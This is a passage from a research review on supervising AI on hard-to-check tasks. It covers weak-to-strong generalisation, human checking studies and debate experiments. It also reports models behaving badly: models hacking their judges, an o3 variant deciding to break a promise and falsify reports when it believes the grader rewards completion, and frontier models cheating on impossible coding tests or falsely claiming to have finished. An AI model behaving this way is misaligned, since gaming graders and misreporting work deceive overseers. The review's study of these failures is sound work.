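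There is less evidence about training on fuzzy tasks than about judging them, and it is harder to interpret because another judge usually has to stand in for the truth. Wang describes two studies. In creative writing, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2025) found that the size of the reward model mattered most, even when it was far larger than the model in training. Liu and colleagues (2026) found that models easily hacked judges that did not reason before answering. Models trained against judges that did reason scored well with a separate "gold" judge, but partly by producing outputs that exploited it too, so the training would have looked successful if the gold judge had been the only evidence.

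A rubric can also fail even when the judge applies it correctly. In the drug review, a model could meet the criterion about studies that disagree by adding a paragraph that mentions and dismisses them all.

### What training teaches a model to pursue

A model that tries to do what its developer wants and one that tries to please its grader behave differently only when the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts by changing what a model believes about its grader.

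They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained two copies of a model on them. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy writes in the style that its own documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader. They measured this with the difference in log-odds,

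ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q)),

where p is how often a model uses a style when it believes the grader wants it, and q is how often it uses the same style when it believes the grader wants the opposite.

The researchers did not state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a model that reads them there may recognise a test and choose whatever it thinks the testers want. Documents about the grader alone would be ambiguous, because a model might conclude that users want the same thing. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, decided that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

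To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It nearly always identified whom a model had been trained to please, except that the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to imperfect training of that model, which had leaned towards the grader to begin with.

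They then applied the method to four stages of a training run for a version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the model's preference for the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law grew during training. Its preferences among the other three changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more responsive to documents. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests, and the results were mixed on the other two.

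In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish the task only by breaking the promise. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
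|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

When the late model believed that the grader rewards completion, it broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents. This is consistent with the model having assumed something similar all along. In one transcript, it recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, considered what the grader would mark as a pass, and decided to make the promise and break it. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second task, in which the model had to decide whether to falsify a report.

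The 9% matters as much as the 87%. A late model that believed the grader rewards honesty would look trustworthy in an honesty test, but its good behaviour would depend on that belief. The official might get honest drug reviews from such a model only as long as it expected someone to check for honesty.

Reward hacking seems to strengthen this tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on its rewards. On one feature of coding style, beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the same comparison showed the shift growing only from 2 points to 15.

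The finding may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after training on automatically checked rewards. The effect did not appear. The replication was a training-course project and used a different model, so it does not refute the o3 result, but it counts against the idea that this kind of training always produces reward-seeking.

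How varied the training is may explain such differences. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can dominate after training if the training is varied enough, however rare it was beforehand.

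An invented example shows why. Suppose training has 1,000 rounds, and each round gives 1% more weight to every strategy that works on that round's task. A specialised habit works on one kind of task. Aiming at the grader works on every kind, but starts with a thousandth of the weight of each habit. If there is only one kind of task, both strategies grow at the same rate, and aiming at the grader still has a thousandth of the habit's weight at the end. If the rounds are split evenly among 100 kinds of task, each habit gains weight in only 10 rounds and grows by about 10%. Aiming at the grader gains weight in all 1,000 rounds and grows about 21,000-fold, so it ends with about 19 times the weight of each habit.

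The example assumes that doing what the developer intended is not a general strategy. If it is, it spreads as fast as reward-seeking, and the outcome depends on which was more common at the start and how often the grader rewards something the developer did not want. Højmark and colleagues point out that training on more varied tasks, the usual remedy for a narrow bad habit, may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts the grader also scores well on the new tasks. Training could penalise such a model only on tasks where its prediction is wrong, or where the developer knows that the grader is wrong and can correct it.

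## Experiments on learning from weak or easier supervision

A developer who cannot get a better judge could instead rely on the model to generalise beyond what the judge can teach it. The official's verdicts on drug reviews will sometimes be wrong, but a model that has read a great deal of pharmacology might learn from them what a good review is without learning the official's mistakes. Or the developer could train the model only on questions that somebody can check, and hope that the skill carries over to the rest. Bowkis and colleagues consider this kind of generalisation and scalable oversight the leading candidates for training models on hard-to-supervise tasks. But developers cannot directly evaluate the model's performance on the hard task, so they have to predict it.

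### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

*Weak-to-strong generalisation* occurs when a stronger model, trained on a weaker supervisor's labels, outperforms that supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied it at OpenAI by putting a small model in the place of the human supervisor. The experiment had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor, and its predictions on fresh examples are the weak labels.
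2. Fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on the weak labels alone.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, meaning what the student could have reached with perfect supervision.

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has closed 12 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the performance gap recovered is 60%. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would recover 0%. Using models related to GPT-4, Burns and colleagues found that students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts.

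| Task | Gap recovered with plain fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence, which raised the figure from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest supervisors, up to about 40% when the two models were close | Training a chain of intermediate models |
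| Predicting people's choices between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the answers, which added 10 to 20 points |

The last row matters most for supervision because human judgement usually enters training through a reward model. Burns and colleagues could not explain why reward modelling went so much worse than the language questions, and concluded that ordinary training on human feedback will probably work poorly for superhuman models without further methods. They measured only the reward models' accuracy and did not train anything against them, so the results don't show whether such a reward model would withstand reward hacking.

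The confidence method mixes each weak label with the student's own verdict:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's verdict.

Say the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, the student leans towards true, and α is 0.75. The target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training strengthens the student's disagreement. This helps if the student is usually right when it disagrees, and otherwise entrenches its mistakes. The method also set the cut-off between the student's verdicts so that half of the examples counted as true, which suited these balanced datasets but would not suit a search for rare failures. When EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran follow-up tests of several methods, only a version of the confidence method showed possible signs of consistent improvement. (Anthropic later set automated AI researchers to work on the same problem.)

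### Why a student can beat its supervisor

Training rewards the student for agreeing with the supervisor even when the supervisor is wrong, so it is not obvious why the student should do better than the supervisor. Burns and colleagues suggest that the student already learned most of what it needs during pretraining. For example, a large model may already represent whether a scientific claim is sound, so the weak labels only need to indicate that this is what it should report.

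In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how pretraining affects whether a student model can outperform its weak supervisor. They used hundreds of versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo, saved at different points in pretraining. Early versions failed to beat their supervisors, later ones succeeded, and the change was fairly abrupt. In their mathematical model, a student with no pretraining starts in a random direction almost unrelated to the target and cannot learn a hard concept even from correct labels. Pretraining brings the student close enough to the target that training on weak labels moves it closer, until the supervisor's bias prevents further progress.

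*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Awano and Suzuki (2026), gives a related proof that, in small two-layer networks, weak labels can bring out a feature that pretraining has roughly located while leaving the features for other tasks intact. Standard fine-tuning on less targeted inputs can erase other features that resemble the target. The proof assumes that pretraining has already located the feature, so it explains how weak labels could draw out knowledge but not whether a given model has it.

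Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the large models may have seen similar questions, with answers, in their pretraining text, which could explain the results. To avoid this problem, they ran a test with images. AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, supervised a newer model that had pretrained on images without labels and so had not seen the answers. The student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, recovering about 42% of the gap between AlexNet and the ceiling.

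The other part of the explanation is the kind of errors the supervisor makes. If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, the student cannot predict which ones, and the rule that fits the labels best is still the true one. With enough examples, the student can become much more accurate than its labels. But if the supervisor is wrong about every long question, the student can easily learn the rule "give the opposite answer when the question is long." Burns and colleagues constructed sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different kinds of error, and the results varied widely. With real weak supervisors, larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller students did.

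A supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to what a student will learn from it. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for students that learn by linear methods, which copy only the supervisor errors they can represent. In their example, the supervisors in two different worlds both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other. This could happen, for example, if the supervisor's error consisted of parts of 4 and 1, and the student would have an error of 2 even with perfect labels. If the student can represent only the smaller part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it can represent only the larger part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than its supervisor's.

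Li and Cai also show that unlabelled examples, however many, may not reveal which of two such worlds is the real one. Some correct labels are needed, though possibly few. Fine-tuning a language model is not linear, so the exact results don't apply to it, but the warning seems reasonable. An official who makes random mistakes about drug reviews could be a better teacher than a more accurate one who always trusts the largest registry.

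### Why human errors may be easier to copy

These experiments use small models as supervisors, but the eventual plan is to use people, and Burns and colleagues think this difference may make their results too optimistic. A language model pretrains on an enormous amount of human writing, so it learns to predict what people will say, including when they are wrong. It gets no comparable practice at predicting the mistakes of a particular small model. For example, many people neglect the patients who drop out of a registry, and a model could easily learn that the official will too. It would then match the official's labels better by predicting what the official would say than by saying what is true.

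To see how much imitation could hurt, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every question giving the weak supervisor's verdict and asking what the student thought. The student could then copy the verdict without having to predict it. The share of the performance gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from around 80% to about 5% with the confidence method. This is an extreme case, since a student would not normally see its supervisor's answer. But a model that predicts people very well can copy them almost as easily. Burns and colleagues suggested testing whether this matters by having third-grade schoolchildren supervise the strongest models.

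### When the gain disappears

Adding more labels from a weak teacher can make the student worse. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a teacher and a student that are the same kind of linear model, with the student trained only on the teacher's predictions. The student does better than the teacher only with an intermediate number of predictions, because with too few it learns little and with too many it can reproduce the teacher, including its noise. If the student has more features than the teacher, there is also a regime in which more labels help because the student's size is the limiting factor. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), which found that adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the gain even when the student was much more capable than the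 teacher.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against training the student too long, and adds that the supervisor's confidence should match how often it is right. In practice, it is hard to know when to stop. In the OpenAI experiments on language questions, using the correct answers to choose the best stopping point raised the share of the gap recovered by 15 percentage points. Using agreement with the weak labels instead gave only about a third of that improvement.

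Training on weak labels would work better if we knew which ones to trust. Burns and colleagues kept only the labels the weak supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were only about 60% accurate, but stopped helping at 70 to 80%. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a method for learning when to trust the weak supervisor, and calls the resulting generalisation "near-lossless".

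A student can also do well on the dataset it was trained on but fail to carry those gains over to similar ones. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on weak labels from one dataset of human preferences and tested them on others of the same broad type, such as other datasets about harmlessness. The datasets could differ in their prompts, answer style and raters. One student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap on its own dataset, but its net transfer to another was slightly negative, at −0.39 points.

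A percentage this large can occur when the gap is tiny. If the supervisor scores 80.0%, the ceiling model 80.1% and the student 81.5%, the student's gain of 1.5 points is 1,500% of the 0.1-point gap. Le and colleagues therefore also report plain differences in accuracy.

They suspect that training on weak labels pulls the student's internal features towards quirks of the one dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, penalises the student when those features drift far from their pretrained state. In one case it raised the student's lead over its supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points. ANCHOR was best or joint best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student that slightly beat its supervisor on familiar data still trailed it by 2.61 points on other data. A reward model trained on an official's verdicts about blood-pressure drugs might likewise fail on cancer drugs, where the trade-offs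 are different.

### From easy problems to hard ones

A developer can avoid wrong labels by training only on problems easy enough to label correctly, an approach called *easy-to-hard generalisation*. Burns and colleagues tried it with chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how people do on them. Models fine-tuned on puzzles rated below a cut-off of between 800 and 1,300 got better on average, often on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2,000, they did about as well as before fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

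Results in other games are more encouraging. The agent in *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) generates pictures of the intermediate positions as it plans. It trained on two-box versions of Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets, and then solved 40% of four-box puzzles when planning five moves at a time. A version that produced only moves solved 2%. Both versions trained on puzzles of the same difficulty, so how well a skill carries over to harder problems can depend heavily on how the model works through them.

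The benefit of training on easy problems can also depend on how the problems are presented. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on easy instances of a procedure helped with harder ones in the same form, except with plain fine-tuning. When the same procedure appeared in a different form, the benefit was close to zero or negative, although a two-stage training programme improved it considerably.

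Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test datasets are too favorable to the methods being tested. For their easy-to-hard method, they trained a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, on true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge harder material. They also tested methods that use no labels and look for a consistent way to divide statements into two groups.

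Most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy on mathematics when the prompt mentioned that somebody agreed with one of the solutions. Nearly all of them sorted political statements by political leaning when the task was to sort them by factual correctness. When the researchers mixed mathematics with political opinions, which have no correct answer, the methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics.

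The easy-to-hard probe did better at spotting malicious computer commands. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it scored a random safe sequence above a random malicious one 87% of the time, compared with 67% with an 8-billion-parameter model. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, which may be more robust. Their main worry is that these failures can go unnoticed. They could see that a method was sorting by politics because they had the correct labels, but the methods are meant for cases where nobody has them.

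### From checkable tasks to fuzzy ones

Developers already train models heavily on mathematics and code, so it would help if this training also made them better at tasks that are hard to specify or check. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the source of the reward between copies.

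| Training | Mathematics | Code | Open-ended chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, automatic checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics improved chat a good deal, but much less than training on chat did. More checkable questions do not seem to close the gap, since a model trained on 46 times as many, from many fields, reached only 30.3% on chat. Although the chat-trained model was trained without reference answers, it nearly matched the mathematics-trained model on mathematics and code, perhaps because the reward model already gives correct reasoning higher scores.

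The chat column shows how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers to a reference model's, corrected for length. A reward model trained on human preferences probably favors similar answers, so the chat-trained model's lead in this column may partly reflect style. Style is unlikely to explain all of it, because the chat-trained model still led by 77.0 to 62.8 on a second benchmark that discounts length and formatting. The starting model also had no training as an assistant, so part of its gain from training on mathematics may just come from learning to answer the question.

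Ordinary chat is also a fuzzy task, but people can judge it fairly well, which is why a reward model for it exists. For drug reviews, developers would have to choose between a checker that ignores the conclusion and a reward model that has learned the official's mistakes. A sandwiching experiment could test whether the checker is better, using reviews written by a model trained only on pharmacology questions with known answers.

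## Studies of people checking AI work

Most experiments so far have used language models in place of human judges, and people may make different mistakes from models. An early trial with people had encouraging results. In this 2022 sandwiching study by Bowman and colleagues, non-experts who could question a chatbot did better than the chatbot alone and better than they did without it.

| | Exam questions | Questions about a long story |
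|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model, weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |

If people beat the model by catching its mistakes, they did what a supervisor needs to do. But when the weighted vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted plausible false claims because they knew little about the subject and couldn't look things up. They also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. A supervisor facing a very hard task would not get that feedback.

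### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, went back to the transcripts. On exam questions that participants got right, they had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 on questions they got wrong. They did best when they sent none at all. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. This is odd if careful questioning was what exposed the model's errors. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may often have done something simpler, which was to answer the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accept the model's. (People may also ask more about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern even if the questioning helped.)

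A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain. The exam questions had four options, so someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25, or about 57%. That is what participants scored alone. The model also scored 57% when asked directly, without special prompting. If the person keeps the answers they know and takes the model's answer to everything else, the score is

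0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 75.5%,

almost exactly the 75.4% that Bowman and colleagues observed. The match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that people always know what they know and that the model is equally accurate on the questions they can and can't answer.

The same assumptions show what happens as models improve. If the person knows a share k of the answers and the model is right with probability m, the pair beats the model by

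k + (1 − k)m − m = k(1 − m).

When k is 0.43, the lead is 18 points if m is 0.57, 4 points if m is 0.9, and less than half a point if m is 0.99. If the model correctly answers every question the person knows the answer to, the lead is zero. The person then catches none of the remaining errors, because they are all on questions where the person deferred.

The strategy can't explain the results on the long story, which participants didn't have time to read. The number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy on that story. Participants described asking the model for quotations or distinctive words and then searching the text for them. This is much closer to oversight, but it works because the story's text can settle the question. The same method wouldn't settle whether the drug damages the liver, because no single passage in the cited papers answers that.

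### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. Each question had two possible answers and was about contract law, evidence law, medicine or the constructed language Lojban.

In the smaller task, 192 people from an online recruitment site answered four questions each after chatting with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting every answer (p = 0.007). Of the 768 questions, the model alone got 192 wrong, and participants answered 72 of those correctly. But they got roughly 100 wrong among the 576 that the model had answered correctly.

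The 72 successes are less reassuring than they look. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, participants caught it contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from several replies, which would not work against a model whose mistakes are consistent. Half of the participants also read arguments the model had written for both answers. Their overall accuracy was not clearly higher (73% compared with 69%), but they did better on the questions where the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs further testing.

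In the longer experiment, 106 paid freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks, researching each question online for about 20 minutes. They first saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could investigate to check the answer.

The list did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74% (p = 0.19). Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 75%. Experts later judged that only 39% of the suggested questions about the wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Recchia and colleagues also had ten people do the research without any AI help, who also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more. Two reached 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106, while two others scored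 50% and 58%. This is weak evidence, because the group was small and outside the randomised comparison, but it is the pattern we would expect if seeing the model's answer moved the scores of both good and bad researchers towards the model's.

The most worrying result is that, on average, participants trusted the model's answer more after their research than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues discuss two biases that could be involved. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to information against it. *Confirmation bias* is the more general tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Several participants explained that they had sided with the AI because they had found nothing to contradict it.

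For one person on one question, that is not unreasonable. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, and research turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Someone who finds no contradiction should become about 82% confident, and someone who finds one should drop to about 43%. But averaged over the wrong answers, confidence should then be

0.6 × 82% + 0.4 × 43% ≈ 66%,

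which is lower than at the start. People who judged their evidence correctly would therefore usually lose confidence in wrong answers as a group, even if most of them found nothing. The freelancers gained it, so they seem to have counted weak support as strong or overlooked contradictions. An official who confirmed one reference after another could become surer of the drug review in the same way, without learning anything about the studies it left out.

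Nobody had trained the models in these experiments to persuade the participants. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing to the people evaluating them. A supervisor whose verdicts are used for training may therefore face errors that are harder to spot than those the freelancers saw.

### Human judges in a debate

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate with people in every role. Their 19 participants, mostly members of a university debating team, argued about stories that the judge couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 did the arguing, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy. In 46% of the judges' mistakes after human debates,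 the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation, which a better debater might have found. In 52% of the mistakes after human consultancies, the consultant had hidden the relevant evidence, and a better consultant would presumably hide evidence more often. But keeping the stories from the judges probably favoured debate, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

In October 2026 Carro and colleagues reported a study of 507 people in which the debaters had no hidden text. The questions covered ten areas of science and technology. One asked whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights or only funded exploratory research. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the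 participants began with the wrong general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never been developed, so the study could measure changes of mind in both directions.

The 507 people were spread over five experiments, and the main result for debate comes from 92 of them. Two other groups also read debates and then had a discussion. The table includes the answers they gave before the discussion.

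| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Changed to right | Changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, later discussed with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, later discussed with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The p-value for the first row is 0.028 after Carro and colleagues adjusted it for the number of comparisons they made. Without the adjustment it would be about 0.003, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for 19 changes in one direction and 4 in the other. Of the people who began with the wrong statement, 35% switched, compared with 11% of those who began with the right one, so they were not just guessing again. In consultancy, the figures were 41% and 44%, so the consultant moved people about equally towards truth and error. Participants' confidence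 nevertheless rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100 after consultancy.

The size of the benefit is less certain. The three groups together gained about 10 points. The headline gain of 16 points is the largest of the three, and neither of the others is statistically significant after adjustment. The 92 people in the group that gained 16 points started well below the 50% that guessing would give and ended only slightly above it. With a sample that small, their final accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 68%. It was 9 points higher than after consultancy, but with groups of 92 and 80, that difference could easily be chance. The consultant also had to defend the false statement half of the time, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

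Carro and colleagues got their best result by combining people's votes. They treated 72 sets of three people who had read the same debate as groups, though the members had never met. With votes weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028). With an ordinary majority vote, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, so weighting produced only two more correct groups after the debate.

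Part of the larger gain is arithmetic. If three people are each right with probability a, independently of each other, their majority is right with probability

a²(3 − 2a).

When individual accuracy rises from 46% to 59%, the accuracy of a majority vote rises from 44% to 63%. The group gains 19 points while individuals gain 13, because voting moves accuracy further from 50% in whichever direction individuals already lean. Debate therefore has to bring people above 50% before a vote can help. Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy, since people who discussed the debate with each other went from 63.0% to 62.2%, and those who discussed it with two models improved by 3 points, which is within the range of chance.

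Participants' confidence was somewhat informative after debates, but not after consultancy. Participants who reported a confidence of at least 75 after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall. A developer could use only the confident verdicts, but would then have to discard most of the verdicts.

AI judges gave mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (p = 0.068) and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn from a debate. Carro and colleagues also told models to begin with a right or wrong belief and had them confer in panels. Conferring raised the accuracy of a panel of seven different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but slightly lowered that of a panel of seven copies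 of Claude Sonnet 4. In panels of copies, correct minorities gave up their answers more often than incorrect ones. Models may treat beliefs they were told to hold differently from their own, so this is weak evidence about how models that really disagree would confer.

The questions were about simple facts that participants could have found with a short search, but they were not allowed to search. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them. In a debate about the drug review, the official would have to weigh evidence, which is a different skill from choosing the more believable of two facts.

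### Checking code that looks finished

People who delegate work to an AI agent usually get a finished product and no opponent to criticise it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this situation by having 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's first attempt was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third it had a fault that the supplied checks caught, and in the rest it had a silent fault, which they missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

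In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it silently ignored refunds. Although rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this fault, entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with usable results. The table shows how far their checking got.

| Stage | Tasks, out of 71 |
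|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two by less targeted means, one of them by reading the code. In about half of the tasks, participants produced the evidence that would expose a silent fault, according to counts by Dissanayake and colleagues, who nevertheless write in their conclusion that participants never did. In most of the other tasks, participants ran the example again, asked the agent to check its own work or tested for a different problem. In five tasks, the evidence was on the screen but the participant didn't see what it meant.

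Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning that a fault remained. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent fault remained. Time was a better sign. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes when they didn't, though part of the difference must be the time it takes to make the fix.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a silent fault came directly after a task with failed checks, participants fixed 12 of 24 faults. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people were in that second group, and the faults varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75% across tasks. Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. They checked just as often, but chose more relevant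 tests and understood the results better. Practice and feedback could both explain this.

### From non-experts to trained reviewers

The people in these studies are fairly similar to the official, but not to a panel of pharmacologists. In the conference version of *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) caution that the bias they saw may not carry over to expert judges, who find checking easier. The coding study gives this some support. Participants who rated themselves as beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so programming skill seems to have mattered more than familiarity with the tool. But the advanced group had only seven people, and they still missed 43% of the faults.

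Trained reviewers have other advantages that a short study removes. They can spend days on a document, ask for the underlying data, consult a colleague or refuse to approve the work. They also learn over the years which of their approvals were wrong, at least in fields where mistakes come to light. The freelancers had about 20 minutes per question and no feedback. We therefore can't infer from their results how often a medicines regulator with specialist staff would miss a bad conclusion.

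In another respect, the studies may overestimate how well people check AI work, because errors were common in them. The model was wrong on a quarter of Recchia and colleagues' questions, and two thirds of the first attempts in the coding study were faulty. A reviewer who sees one serious error in 500 reports has much less reason to stay alert, and expertise alone may not keep them alert.

Expertise is also relative to the task. Pharmacologists reviewing an argument that goes beyond what their field understands would be non-experts for that task, and they too might find nothing that contradicts it. They would plausibly notice their own uncertainty sooner than a freelancer would, but none of these experiments tested that. The planted errors that Leike recommended could test it, if the errors were rare and experienced reviewers had their usual time and tools.

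## Reports from frontier models in use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the tasks and knew the answers. Developers also test models before selling them, and some monitor how their own staff use them. Developers publish some of their findings in *system cards*, documents that accompany a new model.

### Coding tasks with no honest solution

One way to catch cheating without an answer key is to set a task that cannot be completed honestly. For example, one test might require a function to return 4 for a certain input, and another might require 5 for the same input. A model can point out the contradiction, or it can cheat, perhaps by writing code that detects which test is running. If its code passes both tests, the model must have cheated.

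Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks and counted how often it tried to cheat the tests, then repeated the exercise after telling it not to cheat. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a developer's blog post, compares the results with those of earlier models.

| Model | Tried to cheat, by default | Tried to cheat, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
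| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

The newest of the three models responded best to the instruction, but the rate without the instruction did not improve. The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which is consistent with 40 attempts per model. If each model made 40 attempts, the true default rate for Opus 4.7 could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 60%.

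Anthropic's release announcement calls the same model "largely well-aligned and trustworthy, though not fully ideal in its behavior". This is compatible with a 45% rate of cheating on impossible tasks, because few real tasks are impossible. If one task in 200 were impossible, a model that cheated on 45% of those would cheat on about one task in 440 overall.

Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task and counted how often it falsely said it had finished. The rate was 29%, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex, according to OpenAI's system card. GPT-5.5 did nothing deceptive on Apollo's other tests of this kind. The 45% and 29% figures don't show which developer's model is more honest, because a model can cheat and admit it, or leave the tests alone and lie about the result. Bowkis and colleagues cite both figures as the extreme case of behaviour that seems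 to get worse as tasks get harder.

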